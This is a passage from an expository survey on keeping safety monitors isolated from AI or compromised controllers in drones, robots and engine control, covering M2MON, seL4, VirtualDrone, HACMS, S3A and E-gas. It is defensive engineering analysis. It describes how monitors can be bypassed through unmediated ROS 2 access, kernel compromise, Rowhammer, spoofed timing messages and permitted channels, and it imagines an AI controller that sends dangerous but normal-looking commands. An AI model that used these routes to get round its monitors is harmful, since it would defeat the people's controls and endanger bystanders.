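Refusing a write is enough to stop the first three attacks. In the others, one of the drone's devices can no longer be trusted but the drone has to keep flying, and M2MON usually responds in two steps. It first triggers ArduPilot's own fail-safe, such as returning home when the radio link fails. This keeps the response to a false alarm mild and needs little new code, but it relies on software outside the trusted computing base. If the monitor still detects the attack, ArduPilot has presumably not responded, so the monitor sends a signal to deploy a parachute. All the code for this signal is inside the monitor. For faked GPS signals, M2MON skips the first step and deploys the parachute, because the drone can't navigate home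 without GPS.

Khan and colleagues checked the parachute signal with an oscilloscope and against the manufacturer's specification, but did not test it with a parachute. Their experiment shows that the monitor can send the right pulse while the flight software is compromised. They did not test whether a drone would then come down safely, which depends on its height, its speed and whether the rotors have stopped.

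### What M2MON leaves open

M2MON begins enforcing its rules only after the drone has started up, because the drone uses its devices so heavily during start-up that checking every access caused a long delay. Khan and colleagues consider this exception safe because changing the start-up configuration would require physical access to the drone. Their argument covers the flight computer's own memory but not the drone's Wi-Fi module, which they found accepts new firmware over the network without verifying it. A module with malicious firmware might already be active the next time the drone starts. Saltzer and Schroeder had included start-up in complete mediation for this kind of reason.

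Khan and colleagues also exclude attacks by a malicious control program, such as Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran. This exclusion matters more for an AI controller. M2MON keeps working if someone takes over the flight software, because that software can't alter the monitor. But M2MON's firewall looks for unusual patterns of access, and an AI controller that flies the drone into a crowd can use the usual registers, in the usual order and at the usual rate. Only the values it writes are dangerous, and the rules in the evaluation don't check the values sent to the rotors.

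M2MON could host such a rule, since it passes each written value to the code that checks it. The difficulty is working out what the value means. Take the warehouse robot with a limit of 1 m/s, and suppose that its wheels are half a metre apart. If it drives at 0.9 m/s while turning at 1 radian per second, the conversion gives

v_left = 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65 m/s and v_right = 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15 m/s.

A rule that limits each wheel to 1 m/s would block this permitted turn. The monitor has to average the two wheel speeds to get the robot's speed, so it must store the first write until the second arrives. A rule about keeping away from people also requires data such as the robot's position and scanner readings. Each addition makes the trusted code larger. The calculation is harder still on a drone, because the four rotor speeds give little indication of where the aircraft is heading without its tilt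 and velocity.

### Checks nearer to the AI controller

Commands are easier to interpret higher up in the software. A monitor can compare a request such as "Fetch the box from shelf 12 at reduced speed" with a list of permitted tasks and places. Several proposals from 2026 put the check there, but this leaves more routes around it.

*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a runtime governance layer for robots whose planner may be a language model. The planner can't command the motors. It requests a skill, such as grasping or navigating, from a library that describes each skill's risks and required permissions. The governance layer decides whether the robot may use the skill at all. It then checks the particular request and may change it, for instance by lowering the speed when people are nearby. While the skill runs, a monitor looks for violations and can pause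 the robot, start a recovery routine or call a human.

The paper includes a proof that no request can bypass the first two checks. The proof assumes that the machine accepts commands only from the governance layer, so it follows easily that every command has passed through the layer. Making that assumption hold is harder. On a real robot, the skills would typically send their commands through ROS 2, an open-source framework in which programs exchange messages over named channels called topics. Any other program that can publish on the arm's command topic or open the connection to the motor driver can bypass the layer. Qin and colleagues also examined 240,000 logged decisions and found no action that had skipped the checks, but a command that bypassed the layer would not appear in the layer's log.

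A check can also reach the wrong verdict. In 1,000 simulated trials with an arm on a mobile base, the layer let through 17 of 507 unauthorised requests. Its average interception rate was 96.2%, the same as that of two simpler designs that only filter requests in advance. The watcher also detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during execution, while the simpler designs detected none. But the 61.3% is weak evidence about real robots, because the simulation decided each detection by a random draw. The researchers set the probability of detection between 30% and 90% depending on the environment, with an average of 60%.

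*AEROS* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), by much the same team, describes a related design. Each robot has one persistent AI agent, and developers extend its abilities with installable modules. Each module declares which sensors and motors it needs. The runtime, the software layer that executes the modules' skills, includes a "policy sandbox" that checks every action against these declarations and general limits on motion before forwarding it to ROS 2 or the simulator.

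The sandbox blocked every invalid request in 1,800 checks (18 kinds of request, each repeated 100 times). These included a request for a knife, which was a forbidden tool, and an attempt to use one module's skill under another's permissions. Qin and colleagues call this result "deterministic by construction", since the sandbox applies fixed rules. The test therefore confirms that the sandbox implements its rules, but does not show whether a module could bypass it. If the developer's code inside a module can open its own connection to ROS 2, it can send motor commands without going through the runtime, regardless of what the module declares. To prevent this, the operating system or the hardware would have to deny modules direct access to ROS 2, the drivers and the robot's maintenance tools.

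*Harness Engineering for Physical AI* (Lee, Chae and Park, 2026) proposes moving the check one level down, into the middleware that carries messages between the robot's programs. Its Physical AI Harness has three functions. "Projection" tests each output of the AI model before it enters the control loop. "Isolation" reserves a limited share of processor time and network capacity for the model. "Transfer" hands control to a verified fallback when the model leaves the conditions it was designed for.

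Lee and colleagues put safety enforcement in the middleware because a learned model can disturb a robot in three ways: its commands change the motion, its varying computing time upsets the schedule, and its messages occupy the network. The operating system can control the schedule but can't tell whether a steering command is safe, while the application can judge the command but can't control the schedule. The middleware has some influence over all three. ROS 2 already lets developers declare many limits, but often doesn't enforce them. It can check that a configuration setting lies within a permitted range, but doesn't apply such a range to each command that a policy publishes. It can also report that a message is late, but doesn't then switch to a fallback.

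Lee and colleagues propose the harness but present no finished system. They acknowledge that a layer the middleware doesn't observe, such as a network interface that reorders messages, can defeat a rule enforced in the middleware. Software that writes directly to the motor's registers is another such layer. Privilege is also a problem, because in ROS 2 the middleware is largely a library that each program loads into its own memory. If the test runs where the model's output leaves the program, it shares that memory with the AI controller, just like the speed clamp inside the policy's program. To get execution separation, a designer has to put the test in the receiving program or in a separate program that has sole access to the motors.

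*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) applies the harness to robotaxis and delivery robots. The proposed design would accept a steering or speed command only if it stays within a safety envelope, which a model learns from simulated hazards. Odinokov and Yavorskiy call this test the final step before physical execution, but it is final only if no software below it can issue its own commands. The learned envelope would also be part of the trusted computing base and would be much harder to analyse than a fixed limit. Their proof of concept is still in progress.

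These designs show that one check is rarely enough. A monitor at the registers can guarantee that it receives every command from the processor, and can enforce simple limits on speed or force. A higher-level monitor can judge whether the task makes sense, as long as something below it blocks commands from all other senders. M2MON's microkernel could do this, for example, by accepting motor commands only from the program that contains the higher-level monitor.

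### Between the check and the movement

Even with a single path to the motors, there is a delay between when the monitor approves an action and when the machine carries it out. Programmers call this the "time of check to time of use" problem, and it takes several forms in a robot.

The action itself may change after the monitor approves it. Suppose the AI controller writes a proposed speed of 0.8 m/s to shared memory. The monitor approves it, but the controller overwrites it with 2 m/s before the motor driver reads it. The monitor can prevent this by copying the proposal into its own memory, then checking and forwarding the copy. M2MON does something similar for a single register, since the monitor that checks the value also writes it.

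The surroundings may also change after an approval, as when someone steps into the empty aisle. If a robot moves at 1 m/s and a person walks towards it at 1.5 m/s, the gap between them shrinks by 25 centimetres in a tenth of a second and by 5 metres in two seconds. M2MON can't solve this by writing the value itself, because the register keeps the approved speed until another write replaces it. A governance layer may approve a whole trip or grasp at once, and safety during that time depends on the watcher.

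Finally, someone may use an approval twice. The command "move forward half a metre" may be safe the first time but send the robot into a shelf the second. This can also happen by accident, for instance if a program resends a message because it received no reply.

Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company in Chengdu, address these problems with an "execution grant", a permission that is valid for one exact action and for one use. The AI system first has to specify its action completely, with no detail left for later. The software then puts the description into a standard form and computes a short fingerprint from it. If x is the approved action and x′ is the action that someone later tries to carry out, the grant works only when

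id(x′) = id(x),

where id is the fingerprint. Changing the speed from 0.8 to 0.9 m/s produces a different fingerprint, so the system has to request a new approval.

Approval also requires valid evidence, such as a recent scan that shows a clear path. Unknown, missing, expired or contradictory evidence does not count. When the system tries to use the grant, a second check confirms that the conditions still hold and that the grant has not expired or been used or withdrawn. The system must perform this check, mark the grant as used and carry out the action in one indivisible step. Otherwise two programs could both find the grant unused and act on it.

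In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues ran 32 competing attempts to claim the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one program tried to withdraw a grant while another tried to use it, and every trial ended in a permitted state. The tests used a financial transfer as the example and kept records in one program's memory, so the results are not evidence about timing in a robot. Wu and colleagues also state that their specification doesn't provide complete mediation. If a motor driver accepts commands from another program without a grant, the grants don't protect against that program.

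A movement also takes time, whereas a money transfer happens at one moment. A grant for "drive to shelf 12" would be checked only at the start, leaving the whole journey uncovered. A designer can divide the journey into short grants, like the motor permission that expires every tenth of a second, but then the monitor needs fresh evidence ten times a second.

The fallback controller must be able to brake without waiting for a new grant. Otherwise, if the scanner fails, a rule that blocks every action without valid evidence would also block the command to stop. This gives the fallback controller its own path to the brakes, and the designer has to make sure the AI controller can't use it.

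## Isolating the monitor on a shared processor

Many robots and drones have room for only one main computer, so the monitor has to share a processor with the AI controller. M2MON separates the two by giving a small kernel a privilege the rest of the drone's software lacks. Other designs place the boundary elsewhere, and they differ in what the AI controller would have to defeat to change the monitor or switch it off. The table lists five arrangements, from the weakest boundary to the strongest.

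| Where the monitor runs | What the AI controller would have to defeat | Software that must work correctly |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI controller's own program | Nothing, since one stray memory write is enough | The whole program, its libraries and the operating system |
| In a separate process | The operating system, or careless permissions | The monitor and the operating system, often millions of lines |
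| In a more privileged processor mode | A small kernel that controls the memory protection hardware | The kernel and the monitor, about 5,000 lines in M2MON |
| Outside a virtual machine that contains the AI controller | The hypervisor and the virtual devices it provides | The hypervisor, the monitor and any operating system they run on |
| In a component on a formally verified microkernel | A kernel with a mathematical proof of isolation, or one of the proof's assumptions | About 10,000 lines of verified kernel, plus the monitor and its drivers |

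A stronger boundary can require trusting more code. For instance, a hypervisor that runs on top of Linux depends on far more code than M2MON does.

### One program or two

Nothing isolates the speed clamp from the policy, because both run in the same program. If a language model directs the robot, a safety instruction in the model's prompt has the same weakness. Fokou (2026) argues in *PARALLAX* that the model processes such an instruction through the same mechanism as any hostile text it reads, so hostile text may override the instruction.

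A monitor in a separate process has its own memory, and the operating system prevents the AI controller from reading or changing it. But on most operating systems, the controller can still terminate the monitor if both run under the same user account. The monitor therefore needs its own account, and the AI controller must not have administrator rights.

Software agents, which run commands and edit files instead of driving motors, raise the same problem. A checker can control such an agent only if it has four properties. It must run outside the agent's process. It must approve or refuse each action beforehand, and the agent must have no way to act without going through it. It must fail closed, so that the action is blocked if the request is invalid or the checker crashes. It must also sign a record of its decisions that outsiders can verify without trusting the agent's system. On a drone,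 failing closed has to mean handing over to the fallback controller.

Parallax, Fokou's design for AI agents on ordinary computers, runs as three processes. One manages start-up and restarts, and a security boundary separates the other two, the agent and the engine. The agent process contains the language model's conversation and can only send requests to the engine process, which checks them and carries out those that pass. At every start, the agent process attempts several actions that should be blocked, such as writing a file to the disk. If any attempt succeeds, the system does not start. A robot could run a similar test with its motor power switched off.

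Fokou tested Parallax on the assumption that an attacker had already compromised the agent. The test bypassed the language model and sent harmful requests directly to the checker, because the three main models Fokou tried had refused every harmful request themselves, leaving the checker nothing to block. In its default setting, Parallax blocked 277 of 280 attacks (98.9%) and raised no false alarms. In its strictest setting, it blocked all 280.

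These are Fokou's own tests of Fokou's own system. They measure how well the checker screens requests rather than the strength of the process boundary, because every attack arrived through the channel meant for requests. The engine process also includes a web server, browser automation and the code that runs commands, and a flaw in any of these could compromise the checker. One of the checks, a learned classifier, adds about 1.9 seconds to an action, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel almost two metres.

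### What a shared operating system leaves exposed

The kernel of an ordinary operating system can read and change the memory of every process. The AI controller uses this kernel constantly, for camera images, network messages and access to the graphics processor. A flaw in any driver that runs in kernel mode could therefore let the controller, or an attacker who has taken it over, alter the monitor. A kernel crash would stop both the controller and the monitor.

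*VirtualDrone* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the danger in flight. The quadcopter ran ArduPilot, flight software with a geo-fence that keeps the aircraft out of no-fly zones. While the drone followed its planned route, an attack program that controlled the operating system disabled the geo-fence in ArduPilot's memory and moved a waypoint. The drone then flew into a no-fly zone. Putting the geo-fence in a separate process would not have protected it, because a program that controls the kernel can change any process's memory.

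M2MON avoids this problem because its operating system runs without privilege. But ArduPilot's own fail-safe also runs without privilege, alongside any AI controller, so the parachute signal is the only protected response. A designer who wants to protect a complete fallback controller needs a trusted side large enough to hold it.

### VirtualDrone and the hypervisor

A hypervisor isolates the monitor by running the AI controller and a whole operating system inside a virtual machine. This guest operating system still manages its own programs, but the processor translates each of the guest's memory addresses a second time, using a table that only the hypervisor can edit. An attacker who controls the guest's kernel therefore can't address memory outside the virtual machine.

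VirtualDrone applies this to the Simplex architecture. Yoon and colleagues built it on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small computer with a four-core processor, and gave one core to the virtual machine, which runs Linux, ArduPilot, the user's applications and the network services. The host, the trusted system outside the virtual machine, runs the monitor and a second copy of ArduPilot as the fallback controller.

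The guest has no access to the drone's real sensors or motors. The host reads the sensors and sends the guest copies of the measurements at fixed rates: 200 times a second for the motion sensor, 50 for the compass, 25 for the barometer and 5 for GPS. The guest's ArduPilot processes these measurements as if it had read the sensors itself and returns its motor outputs 200 times a second. The host can check the outputs before it applies them to the motors.

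Yoon and colleagues rejected a design in which the guest uses the sensors directly and the host filters its requests, because the guest could change a sensor's settings or keep it so busy that the host couldn't read it. Some sensors also need several steps for one reading. The host has to request a compass measurement, wait ten milliseconds and then collect it, and a command from the guest during the wait could spoil the result.

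The host also keeps the radio link to the ground station and the receiver for the pilot's remote control. An operator can send the host a command to take over and fly home, and the host doesn't pass this command to the guest. The host can compare the position the guest reports to the ground with the position from the real GPS receiver. The geo-fence also runs on the host, where the attack program in the guest can't switch it off.

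In one test, Yoon and colleagues terminated the guest's flight controller in mid-air. The drone flew without control for about 300 milliseconds and began to tilt. When the error in its rotation passed a set threshold, the host took over and steadied it. The host also recovered the drone after a radio message made one control setting 180 times larger than normal. In a third test, an attacker used the radio link to send the drone to a new destination. The drone couldn't detect this as an attack, but the ground station detected the unexpected messages and commanded the host to fly home.

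The prototype's weak point is its large trusted computing base. The host runs a complete Linux system and QEMU, a large program that creates the virtual machine. Yoon and colleagues assume that QEMU's communication links are secure. The fallback is ArduPilot's standard controller, so both sides may contain the same faults. The host's copy also handles incoming radio messages before the guest receives them, so a malformed message reaches the trusted side first. Yoon and colleagues chose Linux to avoid adapting their software to another system, but say that a formally verified operating system would be preferable.

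### What the proofs about seL4 establish

seL4 is a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of C. It can also act as a hypervisor, so a Linux virtual machine can run beside small trusted components. Programs gain access to things through capabilities, each of which combines a reference to one object with a set of permitted operations on it. For instance, a program can't stop another program's thread without a capability for that thread. In a robot, the AI controller might have one capability for sending proposals to the monitor and none for the monitor's memory or the motor driver.

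The kernel's developers have proved several theorems about it, and a computer has checked every step. The most basic one, as *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (2018) explains, is functional correctness. An abstract specification defines how the kernel should respond to each request. If B_spec is the set of behaviours that the specification allows, and B_code is the set of behaviours that the C code can produce, the theorem is

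B_code ⊆ B_spec.

The code can therefore do only what the specification allows. On ARMv7 processors, a further proof extends this guarantee to the machine code, so a compiler error can't undermine it.

The developers then proved security properties on this basis. Authority confinement means that no component can ever acquire more authority than the access policy gives it. Integrity means that a component can't change data unless the policy lets it. Let s be the state of the machine before the AI controller acts and s′ the state afterwards. For every item of data d that the policy doesn't allow the AI controller to change,

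s′(d) = s(d).

The seL4 theorem resembles Rushby's condition for the monitor's compartment, but it allows for permitted channels, so the proof doesn't have to remove them ("cut the wires"). If the AI controller's only permission over the monitor is to send it messages, the controller can fill the monitor's message buffer and wake it, but can't change its limits or code.

A third property, confidentiality, means that a component can't learn about another without permission. The proof excludes timing, so one component might still infer something about another from how long an operation takes. The theorems about authority and integrity also don't limit the delays when components compete for the same cache.

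### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the hardware works as designed. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017) cites Rowhammer as an example of an attack the proofs do not cover. In a Rowhammer attack, repeated access to one part of a memory chip can change data stored nearby. A program might use this to alter the monitor's memory even though the kernel never granted it access.

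Another assumption is that the developer has configured the system correctly. If someone gives the AI controller a capability for the motor driver by mistake, seL4 will let the controller use it. Such mistakes are easy to make when configuring the system by hand, because it can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. A tool called CAmkES therefore generates the configuration from a description of the components and their connections, along with a proof that the configuration matches the description.

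These generated proofs don't yet cover the whole system. When *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* appeared, the proof for communication code was complete for only one type of connection. A separate proof covers a detailed model of the program that sets up the configuration at start-up, but not the program's actual code. The argument from these theorems to the security of the whole vehicle also remained informal.

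Direct memory access can also break the isolation if a virtual machine controls a device itself, so the designer needs an IOMMU or similar hardware.

A proof applies to a particular version of the kernel. In 2018 the full set of proofs covered ARMv7 processors. For the ARMv7 version that can act as a hypervisor, only the functional correctness proof was up to date. The kernel also ran on Intel processors, but the developers didn't list these among the processors with current proofs.

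### The Unmanned Little Bird before and after

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) applied this approach to real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. One was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter almost ten metres long that can fly with or without a pilot. It has two main computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and moves the controls, while the mission computer communicates with the ground and operates the camera.

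In 2013 a red team, professional attackers hired by DARPA, examined the original helicopter, whose designers had concentrated on safety rather than security. The team gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the attack took less than an hour and exploited configuration and memory errors involving third-party software. The mission computer's 87,000 lines of code ran as one application on Linux, with no internal barriers to contain an attack.

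Boeing's engineers rebuilt the software in three phases, with help from the researchers. They first moved the entire mission application, with its Linux system, into a virtual machine on seL4. This step alone did not improve security, because an attacker inside the virtual machine could still reach everything important, but it let the engineers divide the application later.

The old processor also lacked the virtualisation features that seL4 needed, so Boeing replaced it with an Intel Core i7. The 2018 list of processors with current proofs did not include Intel processors, so the version of seL4 that flew was probably not fully verified.

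In the second phase, the engineers split the mission application. They left the camera software and the data recorder in separate Linux virtual machines and rewrote the navigation software. They also added two components that check commands from the ground. One confirms that a command comes from a genuine ground station, and the other confirms that the station is authorized to give that kind of command.

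Most of the new code was in Ivory, a programming language that rules out common memory errors. Ivory does not guarantee that a program behaves as intended, and its developers had not finished proving that its compiler preserves the memory guarantees.

The third phase extended the work to the flight computer. The engineers rewrote its route-following and input/output code in Ivory but kept the old code for the inner control loop, which stabilises the helicopter. The flight computer still ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a comparable proof. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The helicopter's safety therefore depended partly on having two computers, not only on isolation within one of them.

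### The second red team and the 2017 flight

The red team returned after each phase, with access to the design documents, analysis results, source code and compiled programs. At first they attacked from outside, but in later phases they also attacked from less critical components on board. The developers gave them full administrator control of the camera's virtual machine, as if an earlier attack had already succeeded.

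Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the rebuilt parts of the helicopter or of a smaller research quadcopter. In its final report, the team described the vehicles as "resilient against most forms of attack" and identified no breach of isolation in the formally verified components it assessed. Anderson's warning still applies, since a failed attack doesn't prove that a system is secure. But the proofs reduce the number of places where an undiscovered flaw could be, and the attackers had much better access than an outsider would.

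In an April 2017 demonstration on the quadcopter, attackers started from inside the camera's virtual machine. With a vulnerable version of the software, they found and replaced the keys that protected the radio link, then flew the drone away. When the drone ran the seL4 version, they saw only blank memory. They then overloaded the virtual machine until it crashed. This stopped the camera software, but the drone kept flying and obeying its ground station, and the operator restarted the virtual machine within seconds. The drone's continued operation is also some evidence of temporal isolation, since the radio and command software ran on the same computer as the overloaded virtual machine.

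The final helicopter demonstration took place near Mesa, Arizona, on 9 February 2017, with a safety pilot on board. Rockwell Collins describes two attacks. In the first, a compromised maintenance device introduced a virus through the data recorder's USB socket. The virus could take over the camera and fold it away on the original software, but on the new software it stayed in the data recorder's virtual machine and affected neither the camera nor the flight.

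The second attack simulated a camera supplier that delivered malicious software. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever point the camera is aimed at. When an operator selected this mode, the altered camera software reported a false point outside the permitted area. A geo-fence in the new software compared the helicopter's position and velocity with the area's boundary and made the helicopter circle inside it instead. The safety pilot did not touch the controls during the flight.

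### When a permitted command is the danger

seL4's isolation stopped the virus, but it could not stop the false camera point. The camera software had permission to report where the camera was aimed, and it used the permitted channel to do so. Only the geo-fence, a monitor that checked where the helicopter was going, prevented the violation. This is the main limit of every arrangement in the table. Isolation confines a component, but it doesn't determine whether the component's permitted commands are safe.

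HACMS's designers deliberately did not address much of this problem. They assumed that an authorised user of a military aircraft may give it any command, including one that destroys it. Apart from the geo-fence, their checks on ground commands covered only the sender's identity and authority and the message's format. These checks offer little protection against an AI controller, because it is authorised to send commands.

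*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on the content of commands. It considers an attacker who controls both the ground station and the drone's network software. This attacker can send correctly formatted, authenticated commands that cause harm, for example by releasing the parachute while the drone is climbing. ArduPilot's documentation lists the conditions for a safe release, but earlier research had shown that the software didn't enforce them.

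The design uses seL4 to keep the network software and the flight software in separate virtual machines, which exchange messages through shared memory. A monitor called DATUM checks each message bound for the flight software against rules about its values, its place in a sequence and the state of the drone. Isolation alone would let the parachute command through. DATUM could stop the command, but without isolation, an attacker who controlled a shared operating system could send messages around it.

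The boundary in this design wouldn't separate DATUM from an AI controller that replaced the flight software, because DATUM and the flight software share a virtual machine. Amorim and colleagues put them together because they assume that an attacker can't compromise the flight software. To get execution separation, a designer would have to put the AI controller on the other side of the boundary, with the network software, and let it send only commands that DATUM can check.

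Amorim and colleagues measured the overhead in simulation with ArduPilot and PX4, another widely used flight program. The delays below are averages with 95% confidence intervals.

| Configuration | ArduPilot delay | PX4 delay | ArduPilot memory | PX4 memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux only | 3.42 ± 0.34 ms | 1.01 ± 0.06 ms | 38.5 MB | 89.7 MB |
| With seL4 isolation | 3.81 ± 0.75 ms | 6.69 ± 0.19 ms | 71.2 MB | 121.1 MB |
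| With isolation and DATUM | 4.06 ± 0.62 ms | 6.94 ± 0.19 ms | 85.3 MB | 135.1 MB |

Isolation made PX4's messages more than six times slower, while the change for ArduPilot was within the margin of error. Amorim and colleagues attribute most of the slowdown to the way their two virtual machines exchange data, and expect a better implementation to reduce it. The average increase from DATUM was only a quarter of a millisecond. Even during the longest average delay, about 7 milliseconds, a drone flying at 10 m/s would travel about 7 centimetres. But these figures come from virtual machines on a powerful desktop-class computer, not from a drone's own processor.

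DATUM detected all three kinds of harmful command in the evaluation. The researchers sent the messages directly to DATUM, so this confirms that the rules worked but doesn't test the combined design against an attacker who has taken over the network software.

One of the rules also shows how hard it is to define a safe command. PX4 lets an operator raise the limit on how fast a drone may pitch, or tilt forwards and backwards, to 1,800 degrees per second. Yet earlier research had crashed a drone at 221 degrees per second, just above the default limit of 220, when two other control settings were high. Amorim and colleagues suggest a rule of the form

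n ≤ (m₁P)(m₂R)(m₃F),

where n is the requested limit, P, R and F are three control settings, and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are adjustable weights. The two settings that were high in the crash were P and F. If the product of the weights is positive, raising P or F makes the rule more permissive, although the danger was greatest when both were high. Moreover, F is zero by default, so the rule would then reject every positive limit, including the default one. seL4 could protect this rule from tampering, but it would still be the wrong rule.

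A correct rule can also block a useful action. Amorim and colleagues give the example of a skilled pilot who releases the parachute outside the documented conditions to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash. DATUM would block that command unless an engineer had relaxed the rule beforehand.

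## Putting the monitor on separate hardware

Any separation scheme that runs on a shared processor depends on that processor working as designed, and even the proofs about seL4 assume that it does. Giving the monitor its own chip reduces this dependence. Boeing's helicopter benefited from having separate flight and mission computers.

### What a second chip adds and costs

Suppose the warehouse robot's AI controller runs on a large computer with a graphics processor, while the monitor runs on a microcontroller, a small chip with its own processor and memory. The AI controller can't address the monitor's memory, so the monitor doesn't need a kernel to protect that memory. The chips have separate caches, so a busy neural network can't slow the monitor by pushing the monitor's data out of the cache. If Linux crashes on the large computer, the microcontroller keeps running. If each chip also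 has its own voltage regulator, a power fault in one won't necessarily affect the other.

The link between the chips can weaken their separation. Some fast connections, such as PCI Express, let a device read and write another computer's memory, which brings back the problem of direct memory access. A plain serial line that carries short messages in a fixed format is safer. The code that reads those messages could still have a flaw, but it may need only a few dozen lines. The motor driver must also accept commands only from the monitor's chip.

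The chip itself adds little weight and uses little power. A microcontroller that checks speeds against limits typically draws less than a watt, while Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a common robot computer, draws up to 60 watts. Many Pixhawk autopilot boards for small drones already carry a second processor that drives the main motor outputs. The extra circuit board, connectors and regulator add more weight and power use than the chip, and any scanner or camera that the monitor needs for itself adds the most. This matters especially for a drone, which has to lift all of it. A robot that stops whenever either chip fails will also stop more often than a robot with only one chip.

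Communication also takes time. On a CAN bus running at 500,000 bits per second, a message of about 130 bits takes 0.26 milliseconds to send, during which a robot travelling at 1 m/s moves about a quarter of a millimetre. Waiting for the monitor's next check usually takes longer. If the monitor checks proposals every 10 milliseconds, a proposal that just misses one check waits almost 10 milliseconds for the next, and the robot moves almost a centimetre.

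### A pendulum with its own guard

The Secure System Simplex Architecture puts the monitor and the fallback controller on a second chip. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) built a prototype with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. Early Simplex designs had run the monitor and both controllers as programs on one computer, so their safety depended on that computer's operating system. The researchers also wanted to separate them because Stuxnet had reprogrammed industrial controllers that their owners trusted.

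The test system was an inverted pendulum, a rod that stays upright only if a motor keeps moving the cart beneath it. The task was to keep the rod upright and the cart near the middle of its track. An ordinary quad-core computer running Linux calculated a motor command 50 times a second, but it had no direct connection to the motor or the sensors. The FPGA copied the sensor readings into memory it shared with the computer, and the computer wrote its commands there.

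Meanwhile the fallback controller on the FPGA calculated its own command. The monitor used both commands and the pendulum's angle and position to choose which command to send to the motor. It took its sensor readings from memory that the computer didn't share, so a compromised computer could not falsify them. Here the wiring provides the complete mediation that M2MON gets from a memory protection circuit.

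Mohan and colleagues added a second check, on the timing of the main computer's software. Simple control programs take almost the same time on every run, so extra code shows up as a delay. The control program sent the FPGA a message when it started a calculation and another when it finished. If t is the time between them, the FPGA accepted the run only when

4.6 µs ≤ t ≤ 5.7 µs,

where a microsecond (µs) is a millionth of a second. Outside this range the fallback controller took over. The calculation filled only about 5 of the 20,000 microseconds in each control cycle, which left an intruder plenty of idle time to use. The computer therefore also had to send regular messages while it was idle.

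To imitate an intrusion, the researchers inserted a loop of extra arithmetic into the control program. Even one pass through the loop pushed the time outside the normal range. The FPGA could detect a missing message within 5.7 microseconds, and each message took the computer only 0.05 microseconds.

For comparison, they sent the motor the voltage that would topple the rod fastest, with only the physical check enabled. Detection took five control cycles, or 100 milliseconds. Their summary table gives 10 milliseconds, but five cycles at 50 per second take 100. The timing check was thus more than 10,000 times faster. It mainly adds margin, since a correct physical check should already switch to the fallback controller while that controller can still save the pendulum.

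### Why the timing check suits a learned controller badly

Mohan and colleagues ran their tests with unusually little interference, disabling interrupts during the calculation and turning off a processor core to keep it from disturbing the cache. Traffic on the shared bus still sometimes made a run much longer, and a monitor with such a narrow range would treat a long run as an intrusion. The researchers expected a proper real-time system to avoid these delays.

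A learned controller's calculation time would vary far more. If it normally varied by 5 milliseconds, the accepted range would be more than 4,000 times as wide as the pendulum's, and a lot of unwanted code could run within it. A language model that writes answers of different lengths would be even harder to profile. The researchers suggest narrowing the range by sending a message at each branch in the program, but that helps only if engineers know how long each branch should take.

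Like M2MON's firewall, the timing check misses dangerous decisions by unaltered software. A network performs the same arithmetic whether it recognises a person or mistakes the person for a shadow. The physical check is the part of the design that helps with this kind of failure.

The timing check is weak even against an intruder, because its evidence comes from the computer under suspicion. Software that reproduced the expected messages at the expected times would pass. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge this and propose letting the trusted chip read the processor's instruction count directly. If the timing check misses an intrusion, they rely on the physical check.

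That check covers only dangers that engineers have put into the rules. Stuxnet damaged motors by running them alternately too fast and too slow. In one recorded sequence it set a motor to 1,410 Hz, then 2 Hz, then 1,604 Hz, although the normal range was 807 to 1,210 Hz. A monitor on a separate chip would have passed those commands to the motor unless it had a rule limiting frequency.

An FPGA also has little room for complicated arithmetic, and anyone who can reconfigure it can replace the monitor. For real use, the researchers therefore suggest a trusted microcontroller or a chip with permanently fixed circuits. They argue that the trusted chip would rarely need changes, because new features go into the main controller. They also assume that trusted engineers make any updates in person, which is not true of vehicles that receive software by radio.

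### Engines with three levels of monitoring

For decades, car makers have put the monitor on a small second chip. Electronic throttles removed the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine, so a software error could in principle make a car accelerate by itself. According to *E-gas Monitoring Concept* (2019), Audi, BMW, Porsche, Volkswagen and Daimler found that their monitoring systems for petrol and diesel engines were almost the same and agreed to standardise them.

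The resulting concept has three levels:

- Level 1 is the ordinary engine control software, which turns the pedal position into throttle and fuel commands.
- Level 2 calculates how much torque the driver's request permits, estimates how much the engine is producing, and limits the engine if the second figure is too high.
- Level 3 checks the processor that runs the other two levels. A separate monitoring chip sends it test questions, and the processor must return the right answers within a set time. After repeated failures the chip switches off the electronics that drive the throttle and the injectors.

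If a driver lifts the pedal and Level 1 keeps demanding full engine power, Level 2 should detect the mismatch. If a hardware fault has damaged both levels, the processor will probably fail to answer the separate chip's questions correctly, and the chip will cut power to the throttle without the processor's help. A spring then returns the throttle to a nearly closed position.

The separate chip can be very simple because it doesn't calculate torque. The torque check (Level 2) runs on the same processor as the software it checks. This is reasonable against random faults, which the concept was designed to handle. But if an AI controller replaced Level 1, it might corrupt the torque check while the processor continued to answer the separate chip correctly. To get execution separation, the designer would have to move Level 2 to the separate chip too, or isolate it by one of the methods for shared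 processors.

### Safety controllers in industrial robots

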